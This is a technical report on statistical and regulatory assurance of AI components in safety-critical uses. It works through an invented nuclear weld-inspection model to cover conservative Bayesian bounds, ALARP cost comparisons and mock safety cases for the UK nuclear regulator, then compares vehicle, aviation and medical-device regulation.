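The site can use 0.0037 in its fault tree as if it were the model's true pfd. If the inspector misses 30% of what the model misses, the overall miss rate is 0.0011, just above the site's limit of 0.001. More clean tests would bring the model's figure closer to 1/300 but never below it, because the worst prior puts no probability on the model being better than the stated p. Bishop and colleagues show that the figure can keep falling if the assessor also assigns some probability to the software having no faults. That might be reasonable for a simple program with a mathematical proof, but it is hard to justify for a trained model.

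### Why 0.0037 is not a 95% bound

The figure of 0.0037 is the worst-case chance that the model misses the next defect, averaged over the values its pfd might have. A 95% bound is a value that the pfd is unlikely to exceed. The same 100 clean tests give quite different numbers for different questions:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is the worst-case chance of missing the next defect, given the prior belief? | 0.0037 |
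| What limit can the assessor be at least 95% sure the pfd does not exceed, given the same belief? | 0.011 |
| What is the classical 95% confidence bound, which uses no prior belief? | 0.030 |

The assessor's guaranteed confidence in the original claim, that the pfd is at most 1/300, also stays at 90%. The worst prior for this claim places the remaining 10% just above 1/300, where a model would pass the tests almost as often as one that meets the limit. No number of clean tests could therefore meet a requirement for 95% confidence in the claim. If the assessor could instead justify 90% confidence in a stricter limit of 1/600, then 448 clean tests would be enough for 95% confidence in the 1/300 limit, about half the usual 898.

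Each question needs its own worst prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that using the worst prior for one question to answer another leads to unjustified optimism. At the weld site, the prior that produced the 0.0037 would give 96% confidence in one in 300, although the stated belief guarantees only 90%.

### When the prior belief or the tests are wrong

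The next table gives the worst-case chance of missing the next defect for different prior confidences in the limit of one in 300, assuming that the model misses nothing in the tests:

| Prior confidence | No tests | 10 tests | 100 tests | 898 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.013 | 0.0037 | 0.0034 | 0.0033 |
| 0.9 | 0.103 | 0.0071 | 0.0037 | 0.0034 |
| 0.8 | 0.203 | 0.011 | 0.0042 | 0.0034 |
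| 0.5 | 0.502 | 0.029 | 0.0061 | 0.0036 |

An unjustified prior of 0.9 matters less as the number of tests grows. A supplier and a regulator who disagree widely about the prior could still reach almost the same figure after 898 tests, whereas their disagreement would decide the result after ten.

Suppose instead that the assessor is 90% confident that the pfd is below one in 600. Then 24 clean tests bring the worst-case chance of a miss below one in 300. If the assessor can justify only 50% confidence, that chance after the same tests is 0.013, about four times the limit.

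The prior confidence can come from an assurance case. Barrett, Fox and colleagues describe a cautious method that adds up the doubts about the separate claims. If the weld case needs five sub-claims, each with a doubt of 0.02, the total doubt is at most 0.1, so the confidence is at least 0.9 even if the doubts are related. The method gives no useful answer if the doubts add up to 1 or more. Dong and colleagues suggest that their cell-based estimate could also supply prior knowledge for a Bayesian assessment. Whatever the source, the assessor must not count the 100 test results towards the 0.9 and then use them again in the calculation.

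The tests also have to represent real use. Suppose that, even after the clean test, there is a 10% chance that the films were so unlike the site's own that the results reveal nothing about real use. In that case the bound goes back to 0.103, and overall it is

0.9 × 0.0037 + 0.1 × 0.103 = 0.014.

This is about four times the limit, and more films from the same source would hardly lower it. The site would do better to find out whether the films are representative.

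*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) allows for some doubt about whether successive test results are independent. In its analysis, worst-case confidence rises at first as the run of successes grows, but eventually falls towards zero, because a very long run without failure may only mean that conditions stayed easy. At the weld site, a long series of obvious pores from one machine could have the same effect.

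A single miss can undo much of the benefit of the prior belief. The belief that the pfd is at most 1/300 allows for a pfd of zero. In the worst case, all of the assessor's confidence in that belief was confidence that the model is perfect, which the miss disproves, so the method gives no useful bound. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) defends such results against the complaint that they are too conservative, on the grounds that they show what the stated beliefs fail to rule out. The assessor can add a belief that no such model has a pfd below, say, 1/10,000. With one miss in 100 tests, the worst-case chance of another is then about 0.019, five times the figure with no misses.

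Salako and Muhammad also found that incomplete failure records can make a seemingly cautious calculation too optimistic. They considered a classifier in a self-driving car that failed once after about 900 billion correct outputs. An assessor who knew whether the failure was a false alarm or a miss, and set a minimum probability for each, needed about ten trillion more correct outputs to regain 95% confidence. Ignoring the type of failure reduced that number about a thousandfold. Sites that use such records should therefore note the type of every wrong output.

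### Two separate lines of argument

When two separate arguments support the same claim, only one has to be sound. According to Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, a 1996 British defence standard recommended such "two-legged" arguments but did not specify how much confidence they add. British nuclear guidance similarly calls for independent "confidence-building" alongside evidence of good development.

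The weld site might use these two lines:

- The model misses none of 898 randomly chosen defects, which ultrasound has confirmed.
- A laboratory makes specimens with defects of known size and measures how the model's miss rate depends on size. Combining this with the sizes of the site's own defects gives an overall miss rate below one in 300.

Suppose each line has a 10% chance of being unsound. If their possible errors are unrelated, the chance that both are unsound is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. The site's confidence in the claim then rises from 90% to at least 99%, and the worst-case chance of a miss on the next defect, calculated from this confidence alone, falls from 0.103 to 0.013.

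But both lines depend on the site's records of which defects occur. The supplier uses them to choose a representative sample, and the laboratory uses them to weight its results. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the records are wrong in a way that undermines both lines, and that each line also has a separate 5.3% chance of error. Each is still unsound with a probability of about 10%, but the chance that both are unsound is now

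0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² = 0.053.

The shared assumption makes the joint doubt more than five times as large, and the worst-case chance of a miss is now 0.056. A third line that relied on the same records would reduce the joint doubt only to about 5.0%. Checking the records against an ultrasound survey of randomly chosen welds might cut the shared doubt to 1%, which would reduce the joint doubt to 1.3%.

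Before giving credit for a second line of argument, a reviewer should list the assumptions behind each line and look for any they share. At the weld site, both lines would rely on the same definition of a significant defect, the same film scanner and the same people to label the films.

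## Presenting each argument to the UK nuclear regulator

The weld site has to justify its model in a safety case, which ONR assesses. The case must show that the risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). For a computer-based system, ONR also looks for production excellence, meaning that the developers did every stage of the work well, and independent confidence-building measures, in which other people check the finished system.

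### ALARP in practice

A site shows that a risk is ALARP by comparing the cost of each further measure with the risk it would remove. UK law sets no fixed ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate. ONR wants the comparison to cover the risks and benefits of AI over the system's whole life and to include alternatives without AI.

Suppose that the weld site puts the total harm from a leak at £20 million. It still has 100 defective welds a year, and one missed defect in ten still leads to a leak. Its options might be:

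| Arrangement | Share of defects missed | Leaks a year | Extra cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One inspector | 0.05 | 0.5 | None |
| Two inspectors | 0.015 | 0.15 | £200,000 |
| Model and one inspector | 0.001 | 0.01 | £300,000 |
| Model and one inspector, with a second inspector for borderline films | 0.0005 | 0.005 | £330,000 |
| As above, with ultrasound on every weld | 0.00005 | 0.0005 | £2,330,000 |

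Compared with two inspectors, the model and one inspector cost £100,000 more a year and prevent 0.14 leaks, worth £2.8 million. This arrangement also meets the site's limit of 0.001, but the site still has to consider further measures. A second reading of borderline films would cost £30,000 and prevent harm worth £100,000, so the site has to add it. Ultrasound on every weld would cost another £2 million and prevent harm worth £90,000. The cost is about 22 times the benefit, which the site could reasonably argue is grossly disproportionate.

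With this kind of comparison, an AI component could be approved even if it is less reliable than conventional software. Adelard accepts that a site could justify AI that removes more risk than it adds, provided the remaining risk is tolerable. Figures for the table are hard to find because, as ONR notes, operators often have little real-world data for comparing AI with the alternatives. ONR also suggests that a site may need extra protection during commissioning and early operation, while people are still learning how the system behaves. The weld site could, for example, have two inspectors read every film for the first few months.

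### Production excellence and independent confidence-building

ONR assesses safety cases against its Safety Assessment Principles. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), which Adelard wrote for ONR, sets out three elements that the principles require under each heading. The last column of this table applies them to the weld model.

| Part | Element | Difficulty for the weld model |
|---|---|---|
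| Production excellence | Design practice that follows accepted standards | Standards for AI are new, and nobody knows how far following them lowers the miss rate. |
| Production excellence | A modern quality management system | Little, but the system must also cover the films, the labels and every training run. |
| Production excellence | Tests of every function of the system | The model has one function, finding defects, and nobody can list every form a defect may take. |
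| Independent measures | Complete checking of the final software by a separate team, preferably with different methods | The team can analyse the surrounding code, but not the learned behaviour. |
| Independent measures | Checks that the product carries out the design intent | Much of the intent is in the labelled films, so other radiographers would have to relabel a sample. |
| Independent measures | Assessment of the test programme | Little; a statistician can check how the supplier chose the films. |

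In ordinary software, work at one stage of development exposes mistakes made at another. This is unlikely with a trained model, because nobody can trace a requirement through the design to the model's behaviour. For the same reason, independent checkers depend mostly on black-box tests. Adelard adds that good practice may go out of date quickly as methods change.

If an assessment of production excellence finds a weakness, ONR's guidance allows the site to add an activity aimed at that weakness. For example, if only one person labelled the training films, the supplier could have a second person label a sample, then correct the labels and retrain the model if the two often disagree.

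The guidance is less clear about what the two parts are supposed to prove. ONR's 2021 report finds three possible readings:

- Each part shows by itself that the system is fit for purpose, and having both adds confidence because they use different methods.
- Production excellence shows that the system is fit for purpose, and the independent measures concentrate on its weak points.
- Production excellence shows only that the process and its products, such as designs and test plans, are good. The independent measures have to show that the system is fit for purpose.

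On the first reading, the supplier's development records and its own tests would have to justify a trained model's miss rate on their own. On the last, nearly all the justification would come from an independent test of the finished model, which suits the weld example better.

Defective welds are also scarce. If the supplier and an independent team each needed 898 defects of their own, they would use up 18 years of the site's supply. The site would probably propose that the independent team run a single large test, and rely on the developers' smaller internal tests for production excellence. It could not count the large test as two separate pieces of evidence.

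### Two submissions for the weld model

The two submissions below are invented. They apply ONR's published guidance to the weld example, and ONR has not reviewed either. Both use the same test, in which the model missed none of 1,422 defects, and the same trial, in which inspectors caught 11 out of 11 defects that the model had missed during development.

| Part of the submission | Reliability-led | Assurance-led |
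|---|---|---|
| Main statement | **Target:** the model and the inspector together miss no more than one significant defect in 1,000, with 95% confidence. | **Claims:** the model is acceptably safe as an aid to the inspector, which means meeting the same target now and in future. Sub-claims cover requirements, data, miss rate, inspector and monitoring. |
| Scope | **Profile:** how often each type of defect, pipe thickness and film density occurs, from ten years of site records. | **Context:** the same profile, the version of the model, and the films that it must not read. |
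| Support | **Test design:** an independent team draws 1,422 defects at random from ultrasound records, in the site's proportions, and allows one miss. | **Evidence:** the same test, with the hazard study, labelling records, development log, inspector trial and monitoring plan. |
| Findings | **Results:** no misses by the model, and 11 out of 11 for the inspectors. | The same results, each attached to the claim it supports. |
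| Doubts | **Assumptions:** the films represent future welds, the defects are independent, and the labels are correct. | **Defeaters:** each known reason for doubt, with an answer or an accepted residual risk. |
| Inspector | A miss rate only. | **Inspector's role:** when the inspector sees the output, who can change a verdict, and what happens if the model is out of service. |
| Closing argument | **Margin:** the measured bound is 0.00074, against a limit of 0.001. | **Comparison with alternatives:** the table of options, with reasons for adding the second reading and rejecting ultrasound. |

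The margin comes from using 97.5% upper confidence bounds on the two miss rates, one in 386 for the model and 28.5% for the inspector. Multiplying them gives 0.00074, with at least 95% confidence overall.

ONR's assessors would probably challenge the reliability-led submission on these points:

- **Profile.** Ten years of records describe past welds. The assessors would ask which changes in materials or welding method would make the profile invalid, and how the site would notice them.
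- **Assumptions.** The submission lists them without supporting them. The assessors would want to see the test log, the labelling records and a search for groups of similar defects.
- **Margin.** Only 0.00026 remains for every other way a defect could escape, such as a film filed under the wrong weld. That is about one defective weld in 3,800.
- **Omissions.** The submission has no comparison of options, so it cannot show that the risk is ALARP. It also says almost nothing about production excellence.

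The margin is even smaller than it looks, because the target assumes the model is always available. If the model is out of service for one week a year and the inspector reads alone, that week adds 0.05/52, or about 0.00096, to the annual miss rate, which is nearly the whole limit. Two inspectors would add 0.00029, still slightly more than the margin. The site would do better to hold the welds until the model is back. A submission with a heading for the inspector's role is more likely to reveal this problem.

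The assurance-led submission answers most of these points but raises others:

- **Claims.** "Acceptably safe" is too vague without the numerical target. The claim about the future is also harder to support than the claim about today's model, since the only evidence for it so far is a plan.
- **Evidence.** The assessors would ask which documents bear on the miss rate and which only show careful work.
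- **Defeaters.** The site chose the list. The assessors would ask who looked for doubts, how they searched, and whether anyone outside the project took part.
- **Inspector's role.** The 11 defects in the trial came from earlier versions of the model, and the ones that the final version misses may be harder to see. The inspectors may also lose some of their skill after years of working with it.
- **Comparison.** The figures for the other options may be less reliable than those for the model. If a lone inspector actually misses 0.02 of the defects instead of 0.05, two inspectors would miss 0.006. The model would still come out well ahead, but the site should show this calculation.

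One of ONR's human factors principles is that designers should depend as little as possible on human action to keep a facility safe. ONR's 2021 report acknowledges that human oversight of an AI component may conflict with this principle, though it could be a way to gain confidence in the AI. The weld site can reply that people already read every film, so the model reduces the site's dependence on them.

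Under the current guidance, the reliability-led submission would probably fail as a complete safety case, no matter how good the test is. Most of it could be reused in the assurance-led submission as the branch that supports the claimed miss rate.

### The sandboxes of 2023 and 2026

ONR has tested such submissions in regulatory sandboxes, where regulators and companies work through a realistic proposal before anyone applies for permission. A 2023 pilot covered two uses of AI. According to ONR, the pilot showed that new data with a different noise level can make a model perform worse, although natural variation in the training data may make it more robust. Users need to know the system's limits and have clear responsibilities. The pilot's recommendations also included monitoring for drift, for example as motors age, so that the AI does not gradually defeat other safety measures.

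The companies brought much more detail to the next sandbox, which ran from September 2025 to March 2026. ONR worked with the Environment Agency, the Health and Safety Executive and the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator. Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building Hinkley Point C supplied the weld case. Sellafield and Nuclear Restoration Services supplied a case about nuclear waste. The University of York and TÜV SÜD also contributed. The participants held short online workshops to define each problem, then spent a day together working on fragments of a mock assurance case.

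The waste case included two applications. In one, a model estimates how runny sludge is from the shape of its falling drops on video, and an operator uses the estimate to decide how far to fill a storage container. The provisional target is to get at least two drops right in every set of three. The developers had not yet collected the training data. In the other, a model visually identifies particular items of waste, and a separate detector without AI checks their radioactivity. The model detects about 80% of the items, while ONR reports that the existing manual process sends none to the wrong place. The developers aim to work faster while matching that record, so the safety argument depends heavily on the radiation check.

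Several findings bear directly on the weld submissions:

- Since real defects are scarce, developers should decide when they first define the system whether films from other applications or synthetic ones would be suitable.
- The specification should set the balance between missed defects and false alarms, and missed defects may need another safeguard.
- A model with one task and no learning in use is easier to validate than a general-purpose one.
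- A new use requires a fresh assessment. If the weld site wanted to use its model on pressure vessels, it could reuse what it had learned about building the case, but it would have to revalidate the model.
- The site stays legally accountable for a model that it buys. It needs enough expertise to question the supplier, and contracts that give it the necessary evidence and control over updates.

ONR found no fundamental reason why either proposal would be incompatible with existing regulation. This is encouraging for the weld site but is far from approval. The participants had limited information, and ONR says the result depends on the detailed design and how well the developers implement it. Its report is not a formal regulatory position, and a separate ONR team would assess any real application. The project was also meant to speed up the use of AI, and nobody had to decide whether a finished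 safety case was good enough.

### Staged deployment and finer-grained claims

Adelard proposes in its route map that the nuclear industry should start with simple, less critical uses of AI and learn from them. It describes four stages of deployment:

| Risk from the AI | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | The AI cannot interfere with safety functions. | Predicting when equipment needs maintenance |
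| Safety-related but bounded | Guards, monitors or people can catch most failures. | Adjusting an output within hard limits |
| Safety-related and hard to bound | Conventional equipment cannot fully check the AI, but the consequences are tolerable. | An autonomous system with a safe state, where a simpler model can veto decisions |
| Safety-critical | A failure would seriously affect safety, so the owner restricts the AI and justifies it by comparing risks. | A system that always works under effective human supervision |

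The invented weld model probably belongs in the second row if an inspector reads every film carefully. The real proposal is closer to the third row, because a radiographer only samples the cleared films. Either would move to the fourth row if a leak could seriously affect the safety of the plant. Adelard itself warns against using fixed levels to grade how hard a system is to assure, because the difficulty depends on the technology and may change as research advances.

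In the route map's timetable, research on the main gaps comes first and should take one or two years. Regulators might accept the first systems for undemanding uses within five years, and critical uses, such as in control rooms, might follow within three to ten. Adelard drew up the original map in 2021 and concluded in 2026 that the industry was still early in the research phase.

Adelard also suggests that ONR consider replacing the two-part scheme with more detailed claims, arguments and evidence about particular properties of a system. Since the 2021 report, it has objected that neither part comes with specific claims. An assessor who finds a gap in the evidence therefore has trouble judging how much it matters.

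Suppose the weld supplier has lost the record of how it chose the model's training settings. Under production excellence, this is simply a shortfall. With finer-grained claims, the assessor would ask which claims depend on the record. The supplier needs it to support the claim that it can rebuild the model and correct it after an error, but not the claim about the miss rate, because an independent team tested the finished model.

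For AI this seems an improvement, since little is known about which development practices make a model safer. But it would remove a familiar checklist, and sites and assessors would have to agree case by case on how much evidence each claim needs. ONR would also have to keep requiring independent checks, because a site could otherwise argue, claim by claim, that it didn't need them. Adelard helped develop the claims-arguments-evidence method, so its preference is not surprising.

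### International work and new guidance

In 2024 the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. ONR describes it as high-level principles on existing engineering practice, human and organisational factors, system architecture, management over the system's life and documentation of the assurance case. It sorts uses of AI into a grid of four boxes by how autonomous the AI is and how much a failure would matter. The 2026 sandbox was meant to help the industry move gradually from the box where both are low towards the middle of the grid.

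The three regulators warn that people may distrust an AI system and second-guess it, or trust it so much that they stop acting as a backup. They suggest conventional software as a guardrail, better training, and displays or alarms that show when the AI's performance is doubtful. Such an alarm would help the weld inspector only with misses where the model's confidence is low. Adelard complains that published AI principles seldom come with guidance on applying them to a real system, so the weld site would still have to work out what evidence would satisfy each one.

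The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency has organised an international exercise called RegLab on AI, and the Electric Power Research Institute coordinated a similar pilot. ONR contributed to this international work and drew on it when designing the 2026 sandbox.

The British guidance is changing. A government-commissioned review of nuclear regulation made 47 recommendations in November 2025, including a programme to increase the use of digital technology and AI, and the government accepted all of them in March 2026. In June, ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) announced new guidance intended to make safety cases clearer, more proportionate and "a practical tool used by dutyholders to manage risk". That aim counts against an assurance-led submission whose main risks are hard to find among hundreds of documents. The weld site should put the target, the inspector's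 role and the largest remaining doubts first.

ONR has also published a policy on relevant good practice, the established standards and methods that its assessors use for comparison. *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that the policy emphasises that good practice is a regulatory concept, not one prescribed by law. Assessors may draw on sources from approved codes of practice to industry and international guidance. The weld site could therefore cite a method such as AMLAS, but it would still have to explain why that method suits its model.

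The Safety Assessment Principles are also being revised. Consultation closed on 18 September, and the final version should appear in December 2026 (ONR, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026). The consultation document, ONR (2026), has sections on programmable safety systems and safety cases, so the wording of the two-part scheme may change. A site preparing a submission for 2027 should check its headings against the final text.

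## What regulators of vehicles, aircraft and medical devices accept

ONR would probably reject a submission for the weld model that consisted mainly of a measured miss rate, but medical regulators approve many AI devices on roughly that kind of evidence. Developers of self-driving vehicles increasingly have to write a safety case, while aircraft manufacturers mainly have to show that they followed an accepted development process.

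The rules in these sectors also differ in legal force. Manufacturers must obey laws and regulations, but standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. Guidance describes a method the regulator will normally accept, though a manufacturer may propose another.

### The law on self-driving vehicles

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for vehicles that drive themselves without supervision. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of the draft by the law firm Sidley, calls the safety case the rules' "center of gravity". The manufacturer must argue, with evidence, that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk in its operating domain. It also needs an audited safety management system, meaning its procedures for managing safety from design to the end of the vehicle's life.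 Test results must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and the manufacturer must show that its simulations are credible. Once in service, the vehicles record safety data and the manufacturer reports incidents.

The rules set no maximum crash rate. A typical requirement is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". In the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group says the rules rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks.

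The general benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. Consumer Reports (2026) objects that this comparison is not enough without objective criteria for measuring it. As an invented example, suppose drivers in some city cause an average of four injury crashes per million miles, while sober, rested and attentive drivers cause two. A system that causes three is safer than the average driver but less safe than a careful one, so whether it passes depends on the benchmark.

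Neither version of the rules yet binds manufacturers by itself. One version, draft UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. In its official notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave these countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) instead reported that the rules would take effect in about a month.

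The other version is a Global Technical Regulation, which each country has to incorporate into its own law. A country that decides it cannot do so must tell the UN forum why, according to *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not adopt the text. The country has no federal regulation specifically for automated driving. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the general safety standards, and NHTSA investigates defects after the vehicles are on the road. Consumer Reports warns that under this system a safety case could become a manufacturer's own statement that nobody reviews, and asks for independent assessment.

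The EU already has binding rules. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles that operate in a predefined area, run between two fixed points or park themselves in a designated car park. The manufacturer submits:

- a description of the system and its operating domain
- the acceptance criteria and the evidence that the system meets them
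- the normal, critical and failure scenarios that it tested, and how it chose them
- a statement that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risks

A national approval authority, or a technical service working for it, assesses the submission. The regulation defines a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than the risk from a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The submitted documents have to serve much the same purpose as a safety case, although the regulation's articles do not use that term.

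An annex to the original regulation also suggests an indicative limit of one death in ten million hours of operation. Showing this by driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death at 95% confidence, or nearly three and a half years for 1,000 vehicles running day and night. The developers would change the software many times in that period. The limit can guide the design, but the manufacturer has to support a claim to meet it with evidence from scenario tests, simulation and less serious events, and argue that this evidence predicts fatal crashes well.

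In Britain, most of the system created by the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is not yet in operation. Ministers must write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company will take legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to play a central role in technical approval, with separate British requirements for authorisation, licensing and monitoring. As of July 2026, the detailed regulations were still to come, so a developer cannot yet know exactly what evidence a British application will need.

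### Vehicle standards

Three voluntary standards give developers more guidance on building the argument. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic equipment. It requires a safety case, as MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) confirms. The standard was not written for trained models, which can miss a pedestrian even when every part of the vehicle works as designed.

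ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, fills part of this gap. It covers data, testing, safety analysis, monitoring in use and safety requirements for AI, and it calls for an assurance argument that connects them. A PAS (publicly available specification) is a document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard.

UL 4600 covers the safety case for a whole autonomous vehicle or similar product. It lists hazards and topics that the case must address, such as maintenance, misuse and interactions with pedestrians, and it requires an independent assessment. The developer also has to choose safety performance indicators, measurements that would show that a claim in the case has become false. The standard sets no failure rate or pass mark for driving. A developer can therefore comply by arguing well for a target that a regulator would consider too weak, so the regulator still has to judge the target.

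### Waymo's safety case

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, described its approach in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò and colleagues, 2023). The top claim is the absence of unreasonable risk. Below it, the company divides hazards into three layers:

- architectural hazards, such as a failed sensor or computer
- behavioural hazards, such as turning across the path of a cyclist
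- hazards of daily operation, such as a passenger leaving a door open

Waymo sets acceptance criteria for these hazards and collects evidence for each. Its later paper, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), lists 12 criteria for approving a new software version. They include cybersecurity, obedience to traffic rules, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, collision avoidance in difficult situations, and predicted collision risk. A low predicted crash rate therefore does not compensate for a failure on cybersecurity.

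Waymo's safety case uses statistics in two main ways. Before release, Waymo runs the new software in simulations based on past driving to predict how often it would collide with something, and how severely. These predictions are fairly precise for minor collisions, which are frequent. Severe collisions are too rare for that precision, so Waymo also tests the software in specific dangerous situations and compares it with a computer model of a driver who is never impaired and always watching the danger. In reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, that Waymo published in 2022, the driver model avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75%.

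These percentages support a safety claim only if Waymo also shows that the reconstructions are accurate, that the simulated vehicle behaves like the real one, that the crashes in Chandler include the kinds that matter elsewhere, and that the model driver is a fair benchmark. The sample was also small, and crashes between human drivers don't include new kinds of crash that only an automated vehicle would cause, so the hazard analysis has to cover those.

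Waymo says confidence keeps growing after release, as observed results replace predictions. This matches the worst-case calculations for the weld model, in which clean results gradually made the prior belief matter less. But Waymo has published only its methods and selected results, not the full case with all its evidence, so outsiders can judge whether the approach is sensible but cannot check whether a particular software version met all 12 criteria.

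### Why aircraft certification does not fit trained models

Aviation regulators' strict limits on failure apply to complete functions. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a failure that should not occur in the lifetime of all aircraft of one type. No single fault may cause a catastrophic failure in a civil aircraft. Engineers calculate failure rates for parts that wear out, such as pumps and relays, but not for software. Instead, they assign each piece of software a level based on how badly its failure could affect the aircraft, and higher levels require more checks.

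For most airborne software, these checks come from DO-178C, a standard that American and European regulators accept as a means of meeting their binding airworthiness rules. The applicant submits plans, a summary of the completed work and other records to the aviation authority, whose staff or delegated specialists review them. The reviewers check that engineers have traced the requirements down to the code, tested each requirement, and shown that the tests exercised all of the code. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the usual methods as quite elementary, mainly code reviews, automated analysis of the code, and testing. These methods are slow and expensive, but they have an excellent record.

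Suppose a model finds the runway in camera images to help pilots land. As with the weld model, its developers can trace the requirement only as far as the software that runs the model. Measuring how much of the code the tests exercise does not help either, because the software performs nearly the same multiplications and additions for every image. A single photograph taken on a clear day may therefore exercise almost every line without providing any evidence that the model works in fog.

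The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, in the paper EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, notes the same problem with requirements. EASA's proposed replacement is learning assurance, a set of checks on the data and the training as well as on the finished software. For the runway model, the applicant would have to:

1. define the operating domain, such as daylight, certain types of runway and a minimum visibility
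2. show that the images cover this domain and have correct labels
3. record and control how the developers trained the model
4. show on new images that the model performs well enough, and that moderate blur or glare does not upset it
5. show that the software installed on the aircraft behaves like the model that the developers tested
6. connect the results to the safety assessment of the whole aircraft

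EASA also expects a workable role for the people involved, explanations suited to their needs, and monitoring in service. The steps resemble those in AMLAS, but EASA still has the applicant meet a list of objectives one by one and does not ask for a structured safety argument that connects them. A safety case would be a reasonable way to organise the evidence, and air traffic services already use safety cases.

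Learning assurance does not produce a failure rate of one in a billion. Suppose the runway model gives a dangerously wrong position once in 10,000 landings, and a separate monitor that checks the result against satellite positioning misses one in 1,000 of these errors. If the two fail independently, a wrong position goes undetected once in ten million landings. For one-hour flights, that rate is 100 times the limit for a catastrophic failure. The aircraft therefore needs another safeguard, such as a pilot who can see the runway, or the designers must limit what the model can do. This helps explain why the first proposals are for systems that assist people.

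### European and American plans for AI in aircraft

EASA sorts AI into four levels by how it relates to its users. The last column applies these levels to reading weld films, which is outside EASA's field.

| Level | What the AI does | Equivalent for weld films |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information without affecting decisions | Counts films by pipe type for a monthly report |
| 1 | Helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide | Flags films for an inspector who reads every one |
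| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Clears films itself while a radiographer checks a sample |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Clears films with no routine check |

The invented weld model is at level 1, and the real British proposal is closer to level 2.

EASA wants the amount of evidence to depend on how far people rely on the AI. A tool may need no separate qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it needs qualification if a safety-related activity relies on the output without that check. By this standard, an inspector who looks at the model's answer before reading a film is a doubtful safeguard, because automation bias means the check isn't fully independent.

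Most of this framework is still guidance or proposal. EASA published guidance for levels 1 and 2 in March 2024 and proposed a new issue of it in June 2026. In November 2025 it began formal rulemaking with proposed specifications for trustworthy AI. Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply those specifications to each field of aviation. Until EASA adopts final rules, an applicant should expect to agree on suitable methods with the agency for each project.

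The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is at an earlier stage. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) creates no legal requirements. The FAA distinguishes AI that has finished learning before use from AI that continues to learn in service, because the first has a fixed version that an authority can examine. It intends to start with lower-risk uses and develop methods gradually as it gains experience, relying on existing aviation rules and industry standards where it can. SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE have been developing a joint process standard for aircraft AI that could eventually support both authorities.

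### Medical devices and clinical performance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most AI devices through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can go through the De Novo process, and the riskiest devices need full premarket approval. For an AI device that interprets medical images, the main evidence is usually a performance study.

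Such studies normally report sensitivity, the proportion of people with the disease whom the device correctly identifies, and specificity, the proportion of people without the disease whom it correctly clears. If a demand is a patient who has the disease, sensitivity equals one minus the probability of failure on demand (pfd). A device that flags everyone has perfect sensitivity but zero specificity.

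In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a device that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a specialist interpreting them. According to the FDA's decision summary, the main trial enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites, and the analysis covered 819 of them:

| | Device flagged the patient | Device cleared the patient | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease present (198 patients) | 173 | 25 | 87.4% (sensitivity) |
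| Disease absent (621 patients) | 65 | 556 | 89.5% (specificity) |

The 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from about 82% to 92%, so the result supports a claim that the device detects at least 82% of cases in patients like these. The estimate exceeded the trial's goal of 85%, but the data are also consistent with a true sensitivity of 83%.

Like the bound from the weld test, the interval does not account for wrong labels, unrepresentative cases or changed equipment. It also does not cover the 81 patients outside the analysis. If many of them had eyes that are hard to photograph, the device may do worse in ordinary use, just as the weld model might do worse on the 42 films its supplier set aside.

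A doctor also cannot tell from sensitivity and specificity alone how likely a particular result is to be right, because that depends on how common the disease is. In the trial, where almost a quarter of the patients had it, 173 of the 238 flags were correct, or 73%. If a clinic screened 1,000 people, of whom 50 had the disease, the device would flag about 44 of those 50 and about 99 healthy people, so only 31% of its flags would be correct. But fewer than 1% of the people it cleared would have the disease.

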